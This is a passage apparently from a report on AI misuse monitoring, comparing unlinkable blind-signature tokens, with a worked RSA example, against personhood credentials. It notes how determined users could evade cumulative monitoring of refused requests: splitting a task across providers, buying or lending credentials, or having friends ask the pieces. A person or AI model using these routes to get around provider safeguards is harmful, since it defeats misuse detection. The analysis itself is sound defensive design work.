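Suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The user picks the token 5 and the disguise 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The provider raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The user divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Later, the user uses the token by showing 5 and 14, and the provider checks that 14³, or 2,744, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The provider can't connect the two events, because it saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and a different disguise could have produced the same 7 from another token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody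 can work out d.

Tokens let a service count a person's requests, but not track what the person asked across them. They can slow copying, because if each person gets 1,000 tokens a month, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would use up 16,000 monthly allowances. They have no effect on an attacker who needs only six answers.

Unlinkable tokens also make refused tasks harder to monitor. Sun and colleagues found that stopping an attack requires far fewer wrongful blocks when ordinary users keep returning in recognizable groups, but unlinkable tokens make everyone look new each time. A provider could compromise by letting requests share a pseudonym for a day or a week, which would give it a short history but not a long one.

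The provider can't distinguish a sold token from one used by its original owner. Stronger anonymity makes tokens easier to sell, because the provider can't trace a misused token to the seller.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. A trusted issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person a single credential. When the person signs up for a service, their device calculates a pseudonym:

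pseudonym = F(secret key, name of the service)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can recover the key from the result. The device also proves that the key belongs to a valid credential, without revealing it. One person therefore gets one pseudonym at Anthropic and an unrelated one at OpenAI, and the companies can't match the two pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer.

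Personhood credentials are the most useful of these designs for cumulative monitoring. A provider could keep a full running total of each pseudonym's queries without holding anyone's passport. A ban would also last, because the same person would return with the same pseudonym. Mistaken bans would therefore be more serious, since an innocent user couldn't start again with a new account.

Each service can total only the queries it receives. Someone who splits a task between two companies has two unrelated pseudonyms, and the design deliberately prevents the companies from linking them. Adler and colleagues also favor several issuers, so that no single authority can exclude people. But if a service accepts credentials from four issuers, one person may be able to appear as four different people.

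A monitored pseudonym also gives users only limited privacy. The credential hides a user's name, but their conversations may reveal it, and a payment card or IP address can link the pseudonym to them. To provide the full privacy benefit, a provider would have to stop collecting those details, but it would then lose some of the signals it uses to link accounts.

People could still lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest having credentials expire and requiring regular renewal, so a stolen or purchased one would be useful for less time. People may also hesitate to sell a credential if a ban would end their own access. A copier that wanted 24,000 accounts would need thousands of willing sellers, some of whom might reveal the scheme. But someone with a task in four pieces needs only three friends who can each ask a question under their own credential and pass on the answer.
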